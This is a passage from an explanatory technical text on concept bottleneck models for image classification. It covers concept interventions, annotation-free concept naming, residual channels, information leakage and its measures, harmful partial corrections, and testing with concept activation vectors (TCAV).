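The knee errors are root-mean-square errors. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, which probably helped. On birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two models' error rates were at least 6.5 points higher.

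The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its concept errors come from simple linear classifiers trained to predict the concepts from its activations. About nine in ten bird attributes are absent, so always answering "absent" would do nearly as well as these classifiers, which have an error of 9.3%. The F1 score, which balances missed concepts against false alarms, shows the gap between the models better, at 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the ordinary network.

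An error rate of 3.4% on 112 concepts still means almost four wrong concepts per photograph on average. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a single wrong concept increased the species error by 25%.

Koh and colleagues also pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. The background is a less useful shortcut for predicting a concept such as "black wing", because the concept occurs in many species and therefore on many backgrounds.

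### Correcting one wrong score

An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with a chosen value, which can change the model's answer. For example, a model with a linear output layer might have to decide whether a photograph shows a Northern Flicker or a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird is a flicker, but its spotted belly is in shadow.

| Concept | Predicted score | True value | Weight for flicker | Weight for red-bellied woodpecker |
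|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Spotted belly | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Black-and-white back | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The flicker's score is $-0.2+0.3-0.3=-0.2$, and the red-bellied woodpecker's is $0.4-0.2+0.6=0.8$. The model therefore gives the flicker a probability of 27% and predicts the wrong bird. If a birdwatcher changes "spotted belly" from 0.1 to 1, the scores become 2.5 and −1.0, and the flicker's probability rises to 97%.

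In general, correcting concept $j$ from $\hat c_j$ to $c_j$ changes the lead of class $a$ over class $b$ by

$$(w_{aj}-w_{bj})(c_j-\hat c_j).$$

Here that is $5\times0.9=4.5$ points. A correction matters most when the score is far off and the two classes weight the concept differently.

In the knee experiment, correcting just two concepts reduced the grade error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected from its training. A joint model with $\lambda=0.01$ got slightly worse after corrections, because its scores no longer matched the concepts well. The corrections came from radiologists' labels in the dataset, which simulated an expert user. Koh and colleagues say that a firm conclusion would need studies with people. An intervention also changes only the model, so setting "bone spur" to zero shows how the predicted grade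 depends on that score, but not what would happen to a patient if a surgeon removed the spur.

Some output stages take unbounded raw scores, so no number obviously means "present". For birds, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

### Groups of concepts and the order of correction

Many bird concepts are alternatives, such as "black wing" and "brown wing". Correcting only "black wing" could leave both scores high, a combination that the output stage was never trained on. A person looking at the wing can report its colour in one answer, so Koh and colleagues corrected all the wing-colour concepts together.

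Expert time is expensive, so the order in which experts correct concepts matters. For X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected each concept separately on validation images, ranked the concepts by how much this improved the predicted grade, and used that order for every patient. For birds, they chose groups of concepts at random.

Shin and colleagues compared rules for choosing the order in which to correct each image's concepts. Halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order, but 12 when starting with the most uncertain scores, those closest to 0.5. When whole groups of concepts were corrected together, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when starting with the most uncertain. Correcting a group was generally less effective than correcting the same number of concepts from different groups, but it may take less work if one answer settles the whole group.

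The uncertainty rule can miss a confident mistake. In the flicker example, it would start with the back, whose score is 0.3, and correcting that still leaves the red-bellied woodpecker ahead by 0.1. Another rule estimates how much the prediction would change:

$$s_j=(1-\hat c_j)\,D(\hat y_{j=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_j\,D(\hat y_{j=1}\,\|\,\hat y).$$

Here $\hat y_{j=0}$ and $\hat y_{j=1}$ are the predicted probabilities after setting concept $j$ to 0 or 1, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The rule scores the belly 0.13, the back 0.12 and the crown 0.07, so it would start with the belly. The rule did best on SkinCon, a dataset of skin images, but it beat random order by less there than the uncertainty rule did on birds.

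Correcting concepts can also make predictions worse. When a bird part was not visible, Koh and colleagues set its concepts to zero, which treats "cannot see the wing" as "the wing is not black". When Shin and colleagues did this to photographs whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly, the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. Because of majority labels, even a truthful correction can cause an error. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones, and correcting the concept to "white" for one of those birds can make the model predict the wrong species.

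Interventions also usually work less well than the bird results suggest. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero on birds, where majority voting gives all members of a species the same concept labels, but left it at around 29% on SkinCon. Corrections increased the average error of SkinCon models trained sequentially or jointly.

### Getting concepts without labelling every image

Very few real-world datasets have concept labels, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out. One response is to let the network learn its own concepts. Self-explaining neural networks (SENN), which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, compute

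$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_j\theta_j(x)\,h_j(x),$$

where the $h_j$ are learned concepts and the weights $\theta_j$ depend on the input. Training encourages the concepts to be diverse and the weights to change slowly from one input to a similar one. Since the weights vary, they explain individual decisions better than they explain a class. The concepts also have no names. Koh and colleagues trained a SENN on the knee X-rays and tried to read the ten clinical concepts from its learned ones. The error was 0.676, almost the same as the 0.680 for an ordinary network.

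Three other approaches keep the names and look for a cheaper source of meaning.

**Post-hoc bottlenecks** get their meaning from examples or from text. In Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the backbone is already trained. For each concept, the method computes a concept activation vector $v_j$ from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, which can come from another dataset. The concept score of an image with latent vector $h$ is

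$$\hat c_j=\frac{\langle h,v_j\rangle}{\lVert v_j\rVert^2},$$

and a sparse linear layer turns the scores into classes. A wrong name can enter through the examples, as it did when every striped picture showed a zebra.

If the backbone is CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in the same latent space, the directions can also be CLIP's vectors for phrases. For example, the direction for "stripes" is CLIP's vector for that word. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

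With only eight concepts, the model almost matched the original network at separating malignant from benign skin lesions, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). On a different collection of lesions it scored 0.736 against 0.821, although the paper also counts this as a match. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%.

**Label-free bottlenecks** take concept names from a language model and concept scores from an image–text model. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They removed long phrases, near-synonyms, concepts too similar to a class name, and concepts that CLIP hardly detected in the training images. CLIP then scored every training image for every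 remaining concept.

A new linear layer on the backbone learns to reproduce these scores. If $q$ lists one unit's activations over all the training images and $p$ lists CLIP's scores for its concept, training maximises

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot\bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar p^{\,3}\rVert}.$$

The bars mean that both lists are scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to each entry. A value of 2 becomes 8 while a value of 1 stays 1, so the images with the most extreme scores count most. Oikarinen and colleagues dropped every concept whose similarity stayed below 0.45 on validation images. This filter removes concepts whose units don't match CLIP's scores, but it can't detect errors in those scores.

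A concept's name can be wrong because the language model lists a feature that the class doesn't have, or because the image–text model connects the phrase to the wrong images. If "usually round" scores highly for both circles and stripes, for example, the name doesn't describe what the model computes. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which builds a similar model, asks people to check for both errors.

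The second problem can be severe. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares automatic concept labels with expert ones. On birds, the best model had precision and recall above 90%, so most of its labels were right and it missed few concepts. On faces, the best model scored somewhat above 67% on both, and on synthetic pictures of simple shapes the best barely exceeded 30%.

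In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) added a few human concept labels, which improved concept accuracy by 29.95% but classification accuracy by only 3.84%. This suggests that a model can classify well even when its concepts are badly named, so classification accuracy can't be used to check the names.

On ImageNet, the label-free model used 4,505 concepts and scored 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. On birds, it scored 74.3%, compared with the 59.6% that Oikarinen and colleagues quote for the post-hoc model. Most of this gap comes from a difference in the baselines rather than from the concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues measured 76.7% for the ordinary network, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured 61.2% for what both papers describe as the same pretrained network.

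**Discover-then-name bottlenecks** find concepts first and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract a dictionary of concepts that CLIP has already learned, names them automatically, and trains a linear classifier on them. Each concept's meaning comes from patterns in CLIP's activations, so a misleading name doesn't affect classification. For example, calling a concept "feathers" when it responds to both wet feathers and wet leaves would mislead readers but leave the model's predictions unchanged. The same dictionary can serve many tasks, though the paper suggests that fine-grained ones, such as distinguishing bird species, may need a much larger dictionary.

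A wrong concept name can be hard to replace even after a user finds it. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) argues that users of post-hoc and label-free models cannot freely change the concept list without training a new model.

### Making up for missing concepts

A bottleneck cannot use information that its concepts leave out. The simplest remedy is a residual channel, a second path from the backbone's latent vector $h$ to the output:

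$$\text{score}(x)=W\hat c+b+r(h).$$

Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the concept part first, freeze it, and then fit $r$ to correct the remaining errors. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a version in which the output layer takes both the concept scores and the latent vector as inputs.

With a residual channel $r$, the concepts explain only part of the score. In the flicker example, correcting the belly gave the flicker a lead of 3.5 points. If the residual channel added 4 points to the red-bellied woodpecker, it would cancel that lead, and no named concept would explain why. The channel may also contain evidence about the belly that the correction doesn't change. A user can still remove $r$ and measure how much accuracy the concepts achieve alone.

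Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead give each concept more room. For concept $j$, the network computes one vector for "present", $v_j^+$, and one for "absent", $v_j^-$, and mixes them by the predicted probability $p_j$:

$$v_j=p_j\,v_j^+ +(1-p_j)\,v_j^-.$$

An intervention sets $p_j$ to 1 or 0. But the network computes both vectors from the image, so the vector for "spotted belly" can also contain information about the beak or the background. Although $p_j$ is the probability of a named concept, the individual numbers that the output layer uses don't correspond to named concepts.

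Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how much these additions help when concepts are missing. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a bottleneck with yes-or-no scores reached 47.9%, and a concept embedding model reached 64.8%. Their own model has a residual channel that responds to corrections. It learns how concept scores and residual variables vary together, and when a user changes a concept score by $\Delta z_c$, it moves a residual variable by

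$$\Delta z_r=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_r,z_c)}{\operatorname{Var}(z_c)}\,\Delta z_c.$$

With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, raising the concept score by 4 raises the residual variable by 2. Training also penalises wrong answers that remain after all the concepts have been corrected. Large channels needed this penalty. With 500 residual variables, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy without the penalty, but still affected it with the penalty. The method makes corrections more effective, but the channel is still not readable because the residual variables have no names.

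### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Whether concept models now match ordinary networks depends on which ordinary network they are compared with. The table compares results from Marcou and colleagues with those from *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026). *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a training penalty for unneeded information about the input in the concept scores. AwA2 is a dataset of 50 kinds of animals. The basic CBMs use yes-or-no concept scores.

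| Source | Task | Ordinary network | Basic CBM | Best concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcou and colleagues | Birds, 112 concepts | 68.6% | 69.6% | 71.8% |
| Marcou and colleagues | Birds, 22 concepts | 64.8% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Marcou and colleagues | AwA2, 85 concepts | 92.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Marcou and colleagues | AwA2, 9 concepts | 92.5% | 68.2% | 91.9% |
| Galliamov and colleagues | Birds | 91.9% | 65.0% | 77.8% |
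| Galliamov and colleagues | AwA2 | 89.3% | 85.3% | 88.6% |

In both papers, the best concept models come within a percentage point of the ordinary network's accuracy on AwA2. The papers seem to contradict each other on birds mostly because their ordinary networks differ by 23 points, while their best concept models differ by only six. A developer who could otherwise use a bird classifier with 91.9% accuracy would give up 14 points for named concepts, and the favourable comparison with a 68.6% classifier is irrelevant to that choice.

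The newest annotation-free methods have smaller reported losses. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts and matches the ordinary network it imitates, its "teacher", on four of six datasets. It comes within two points of the teacher on the other two, which cover dog breeds and skin lesions, though the teacher for skin lesions is weak.

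## Detecting and controlling leakage in concept scores

Suppose that a concept bottleneck model has to distinguish two bird species, A and B, that both have black wings. It scores "black wing" 0.95 on a photograph of A and 0.65 on a photograph of B, and its other concept scores are the same for both. If $\hat c$ is the "black wing" score and the output stage computes A's lead over B as

$$20\,(\hat c-0.8),$$

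then A leads by 3 points on the first photograph and B leads by 3 points on the second. The model gives the correct species a probability of 95% both times.

A list of the most important concepts would wrongly attribute the first prediction to the black wing, even though B's wing is black too. Rounding both scores to 1 gives A a lead of 4 points on both photographs, so the model no longer distinguishes the species. The decision therefore depends on the gap between 0.95 and 0.65. That gap must come from something else in the photographs, such as the bill or the background, and the "black wing" score leaks this information to the output stage.

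Correcting a score to its true value does the same damage as rounding. If a birdwatcher sets B's score to 1, the model switches from the right species to the wrong one, with a probability of 98%.

The lower score could also reflect reasonable uncertainty about wing colour, for example if B lives in dim forests where the colour is hard to see. The model would then be separating the species by the light, so the explanation would still be false.

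### Evidence from irrelevant and single concepts

Leakage is easiest to demonstrate with concepts that carry no information about the answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used scores for the concepts "4" and "5" to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The dataset contained no 4s or 5s, so the true concept values were always zero. Soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, still predicted the answer better than hard scores, which are either 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test on two artificial datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with soft scores but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, with hard scores.

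Real concepts can leak too. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* describes models that graded knee X-rays from a single concept. If such a model used only the concept, it should do about as well as an output stage given the concept's true value.

| Model | Error in knee grade with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
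| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one concept predicted the grade nearly as well as all ten, so its score must have contained much of the information about the grade. The sequential model did slightly better than the true value on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, though the paper treats the sequential and independent models as roughly equal to the true values. The sequential model's concept stage was never trained on grades, but a fine-grained score for bone spurs may reflect signs of severity that the coarser label leaves out.

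The same paper uses attribution maps to check which parts of a bird photograph the concept scores depend on. With both joint and independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers suspect that existing attribution methods may not suit bottleneck models, so the maps are weaker evidence than the knee errors. Still, the result is plausible, because all birds of a species have the same concept labels in this dataset, and a network that recognises the species can therefore infer the leg colour from any part of the bird.

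Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) explain in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the output stage on predicted probabilities instead of true concepts improves the final predictions but makes the concept scores less accurate and interventions less effective. For birds, Galliamov and colleagues later measured 70.8% accuracy with soft scores and 65.0% with hard ones, both under joint training. Havasi and colleagues attribute leakage to a concept list that is insufficient for the task and a concept stage that isn't expressive enough.

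### Leakage about the task and about other concepts

Task leakage occurs when a concept score contains more information about the output than the concept itself does. Leakage between concepts occurs when two scores share more information than the two concepts do. For example, a "black wing" score might also reflect whether the bill is hooked, even if wing colour and bill shape are unrelated in the birds. Correcting the wing score would then also erase the evidence it contains about the bill.

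Parisini and colleagues proposed a measure of each kind in 2025, which Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use in their experiments. Both rely on mutual information $I(a;b)$, the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. For concept $i$ with true value $c_i$, predicted score $\hat c_i$ and output label $y$, task leakage is

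$$\text{CTL}_i=\frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\bigl\{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y),\;0\bigr\},$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. If A and B are equally common, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true concept is always 1, so it provides no information about the species, whereas a score that is always 0.95 for A and 0.65 for B provides the full bit. Task leakage is therefore 1, its maximum, and rounding lowers it to 0. The measure for leakage between concepts replaces $y$ with a second concept, comparing $I(\hat c_i;\hat c_j)$ with $I(c_i;c_j)$.

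A CTL of zero does not rule out leakage, because CTL compares only how much information the concept and the score provide, not what that information is. For example, suppose four species, A to D, are equally common and only A and B have black wings. The true concept provides one bit about the species by separating A and B from C and D. A useless "black wing" score that separates A and C from B and D also provides one bit, so CTL is zero. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead uses $I(y;\hat c\mid c)$, the information the score adds about the species once the yes-or-no concept is known. This is one bit in the example, so the measure detects the leakage.

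Incomplete concept lists make leakage worse. Galliamov and colleagues measured impurity, the excess information about other concepts. In a jointly trained soft model, it rose from 4.7 to 16.3 when they removed the most predictive half of the bird concepts, and to 13.0 when they removed a random half. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), concepts typically do not fully determine the label in real-world tasks, so most users should expect some tendency towards leakage.

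### Right answers from concepts with the wrong meaning

A model can also reach correct answers from wrong concepts without any leakage. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for birds with exactly one of two features, a black wing or a white tail, and the output stage already contains this rule. The concept stage, trained only on the answers, might learn to score each feature as present when it is absent and vice versa. Reversing both features doesn't change whether exactly one is present, so the model still answers correctly for every bird.

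Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Rounding does not help because the wrong scores may already be 0 or 1. CTL is zero because a reversed concept contains exactly as much information as the original. Intervening to correct one of the two concepts makes the answer wrong, and correcting the other as well makes it right again.

Checking the concept scores against a few labelled images would expose this shortcut. In this small example, training with labels for the wing alone would prevent it, because the model could then give the right answers only by reading the tail correctly. With more concepts, there are usually more ways to get the right answers from incorrect concept scores. The conditions of Bortolotti and colleagues are meant to rule these out.

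### Hard concepts, penalties and leakage losses

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every score before it reaches the output stage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes the strictest version, which also trains the two stages independently. This lowers accuracy because the stages cannot adapt to each other. Havasi and colleagues try to recover some of the lost accuracy with an autoregressive model, which predicts hard concepts one at a time, using earlier ones to predict later ones. The model can therefore learn which concepts tend to occur together, and correcting one concept also changes its estimates of the others.

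Rounding a concept score to yes or no limits how much information it can leak, but several of these "hard" concepts can still leak information together. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns that irrelevant hard concepts can carry unintended information in this way.

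The penalty that Galliamov and colleagues add to training is an information bottleneck. If $X$ is the input, $Z$ the latent vector, $C$ the concept scores and $Y$ the class, training tries to maximise

$$I(Z;C)+I(C;Y)-\beta\,I(X;C),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives their results for birds, with the version of the penalty that estimates $I(X;C)$ directly. Lower impurity is better.

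| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Impurity | Impurity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.6% | 4.69 | 2.00 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% | 65.5% | 4.31 | 2.56 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 69.1% | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 76.1% | 77.4% | 3.90 | 2.72 |

Hard scores alone barely reduced impurity under joint training, while the penalty roughly halved it and slightly improved accuracy. Why the penalty helps is less clear. The independent model gained almost five points in accuracy with practically no change in impurity, so less leakage cannot explain that gain. Ordinary bottleneck models also sometimes compressed the input more than the penalised ones did, and tests of six values of $\beta$ were inconclusive. Given these results, a developer can try the penalty but should measure leakage afterwards, because the theory does not reliably predict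 the effect.

Moreau and colleagues penalise leakage directly by adding the squared difference between $I(\hat c_i;y)$ and $I(c_i;y)$, divided by $H(y)$, to the training loss. They estimate both terms with smooth curves so that training can reduce the difference gradually. They also replace each weight in the output layer with a learned curve, because if that layer is too simple, the concept stage can end up encoding the patterns it misses.

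One task was to sort news articles with images into sports, music, food and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" separated articles about food, music and technology from one another, though none of these topics has much to do with athletics. Later in training, the score had nearly the same distribution for all three topics. The loss reduced average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the loss does not target it.

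A low leakage score is weaker evidence when the model was trained to minimise that score. The intervention test is more independent, and on the news task only the new model improved consistently as the researchers corrected more concepts. On 15 bird species with the larger backbone, the new model was more accurate than an independently trained one (85.3% against 72.3%) but leaked more (0.045 against 0.025), despite the paper's claim of the lowest leakage on every dataset. For both birds and news, the "true" concept values were similarity scores from image and text models. If those scores already contain information about the class, the leakage measure counts that information as part of the concept.

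### The case for benign leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. If the concept list omits scales, a model that has to recognise reptiles needs some other way to use them. Otherwise it will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They are easiest to state for a hybrid model, which has free units without names next to its concept scores. If $Z$ stands for the free units, $C$ for the true concepts and $\hat C$ for the predicted ones, the conditions are

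$$I(Y;Z\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),\qquad I(Y;\hat C_i\mid Z,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The first, sufficiency, requires the free units to contain everything in the input that helps predict the output and is missing from the concepts. The second, localisation, requires the useful information about a concept to be in that concept's own score, where a correction can change it.

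To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, the output error after all concept scores are replaced with their true values. He expects this to favour localisation because training tends to find simple solutions, and using the supplied concept values is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere.

In a bird classification test with only 22 concepts, a hybrid model with 500 free units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without free units. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid model remained more accurate as concepts were corrected. Without $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, corrections barely improved the accuracy of a hybrid model of this size.

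In another experiment, he trained an ordinary network with no loss for predicting concepts, but supplied true concept values to 22 of its units during training. Correcting those units later improved the network's predictions. The units had also begun to predict the concepts on their own, averaging 81% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless, but they hold only when a correction leaves the leaked information intact. The two-species model does not meet this condition, because correcting a number that contains both the concept and the leak erases the leak. A correction does not erase free units. It also preserves the extra information in concept embedding models, where an intervention switches between two vectors computed from the image.

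### Harm from partial corrections

$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ tests a model after every concept has been corrected, but a user with hundreds of concepts will correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) examines the effects of these partial corrections.

Correcting one concept score can make the output worse if its error was cancelling the error in another. Suppose the output depends on the sum of two concept scores, which are 0.4 and 0.6 when the true values are 0 and 1. The sum is 1, which is correct. Correcting only the first score lowers the sum to 0.6, and correcting the second restores it to 1. A loss computed only after both corrections does not penalize the error that appears after the first.

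Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as the resulting change in average output error. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, so the two conditions cannot guarantee that leakage is benign. The proof constructs special cases and does not show how often such harm occurs.

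Their remedy is a second loss, which penalises each additional correction that makes the output worse:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\bigl[\max(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the output error after correcting the concepts in $S$, and the average covers random photographs, sets $S$ and next concepts $i$.

For birds, the researchers chose 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained three hybrid models on each. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

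| Training | Largest harm along the way | Orders with a harmful stage | Accuracy before corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}$ | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

Without either loss, correcting all concepts raised the average output error by 0.0198. With $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ alone, correcting them lowered the error by 0.0019, but most orders still had at least one harmful stage. Adding $\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}$ made the remaining harm very small, although about half the orders still had a harmful stage.

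The percentages count any increase in average error, however slight, so 91.2% sounds worse than it is. But averages over many photographs can hide large increases in error on a few. The orders were random, whereas a real user would probably start with the concepts that look wrong. Harm increased when the concept list left out more of what the task requires, which is when leakage is most useful.

### Useful corrections and true explanations

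A model can respond well to corrections and still have false explanations. Suppose the two-species model gets a free unit that separates A from B, and "black wing" now scores 1 for both. Correcting the wing score no longer does harm, but the black wing still isn't why the model chose A.

Espinosa Zarlenga compares the weights of his models to argue that leakage need not make them less interpretable. For each species, he lists the five units with the largest weights. The lists for the hybrid model and the independent bottleneck share 4.31 units on average, about as many as those for two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points (4.45). This suggests that the hybrid model uses the named concepts in a similar way, but the comparison does not measure the combined contribution of the free units. Five concepts with weights of 3 can add at most 15 points to a class's score,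 while 500 free units with weights of 0.1 can add 50 if each has a value of 1. The 26-point gap in accuracy between the two models suggests that the free units often determine the answer.

He also argues that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept list. Such a list can't fully explain the bird's actual species, but it can fully explain the model's prediction, even a wrong one, if the output depends only on hard concepts that mean what their names suggest. Someone investigating why a model made a mistake may prefer a full explanation of the prediction to higher accuracy.

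An explanation that names only some of the features a model uses can still be accurate if it also reports how much the unnamed ones contribute. For a hybrid model with a linear output layer, a developer can add up the contributions of the free units, which have no names, to the difference between A's score and B's, and show the total beside each concept's contribution. In the two-species example, the unnamed features would account for the whole difference and the black wing would contribute nothing.

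## Testing a trained network for a named concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that addresses specific questions about a network already in use, such as whether it relies on stripes to recognise zebras. TCAV does not change the network. It requires example pictures, the network's activations, and gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as each activation changes.

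### From example pictures to a score

To test for stripes, the user collects striped pictures and random pictures and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the activations of the striped pictures. The pictures don't have to come from the network's training data, and 30 per concept were sometimes enough.

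The next step uses photographs of zebras. For each photograph $x$, the method asks how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in the striped direction. Let $f(x)$ be the activations at the chosen layer, $h_k$ the function that the remaining layers use to compute the score for class $k$, and $v$ the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the photograph is the directional derivative

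$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(f(x)+\epsilon v)-h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v.$$

Suppose that a latent space has two dimensions, the vector for "striped" is $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and the gradient of the zebra score is $(2,\,-1)$. The sensitivity is their dot product, $1.2-0.8=0.4$, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score.

If $X_k$ is the set of zebra photographs, the TCAV score is the share of them with a positive sensitivity:

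$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

A classifier will find some direction between any two sets of pictures, even if both are random. The researchers therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected directions for "dotted" that had seemed important for zebras.

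The user can also ask a narrower question by replacing the random pictures with pictures of alternatives, such as dotted and meshed textures. The resulting "relative" CAV represents what distinguishes stripes from those textures.

In two widely used image classifiers, the method linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras, as expected. It also found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had learned gender as a class.

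### What the score leaves out

The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose four zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −2.0. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75 and stripes appear to raise the zebra score. But the mean sensitivity is −0.425, so the same small step towards stripes in all four photographs would lower the zebra score on average. The researchers mention that a measure could include the sizes. Since the method computes the sensitivities anyway, a user can report their mean and spread beside the score.

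A sensitivity also measures the effect of adding slightly more stripes, which can differ from the contribution of the stripes already in the image. If the zebra score rises with stripes up to some level and then stays flat, an ordinary zebra may already be past that level. Its sensitivity is then zero, even if the network would not have recognised the animal without its stripes. Estimating the contribution of the existing stripes in a single image requires a different calculation, called concept attribution.

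If only linear operations follow the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so all sensitivities are equal and the score for any one CAV is either 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) skip such layers for this reason in *Explaining Explainability*.

A statistically significant effect can still be small. If the scores from 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045 and the t-test clearly rejects 0.5, even though on average only 52% of the zebra images have a positive sensitivity.

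### A test with captions and a medical case

A method like this is hard to check because nobody knows for certain which concepts an ordinary network uses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes an experiment in which the researchers could find out approximately. They wrote captions such as "cab" at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each with a different share of the correct captions replaced by random words. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both.

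The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network should do better the more it had relied on the picture. For cabs, accuracy suggested that all four networks relied more on the picture than the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture increased with the share of wrong captions in training.

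This experiment is good evidence that TCAV can identify which of two very different cues a network uses. But a picture and a printed word are easy to separate, and the experiment doesn't show how well TCAV handles concepts that resemble each other or usually occur together.

In an accompanying study, 50 people looked at heat maps for two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were to each network. They correctly identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Nobody in the study saw TCAV scores, so the results don't show that people would have understood those scores better than heat maps.

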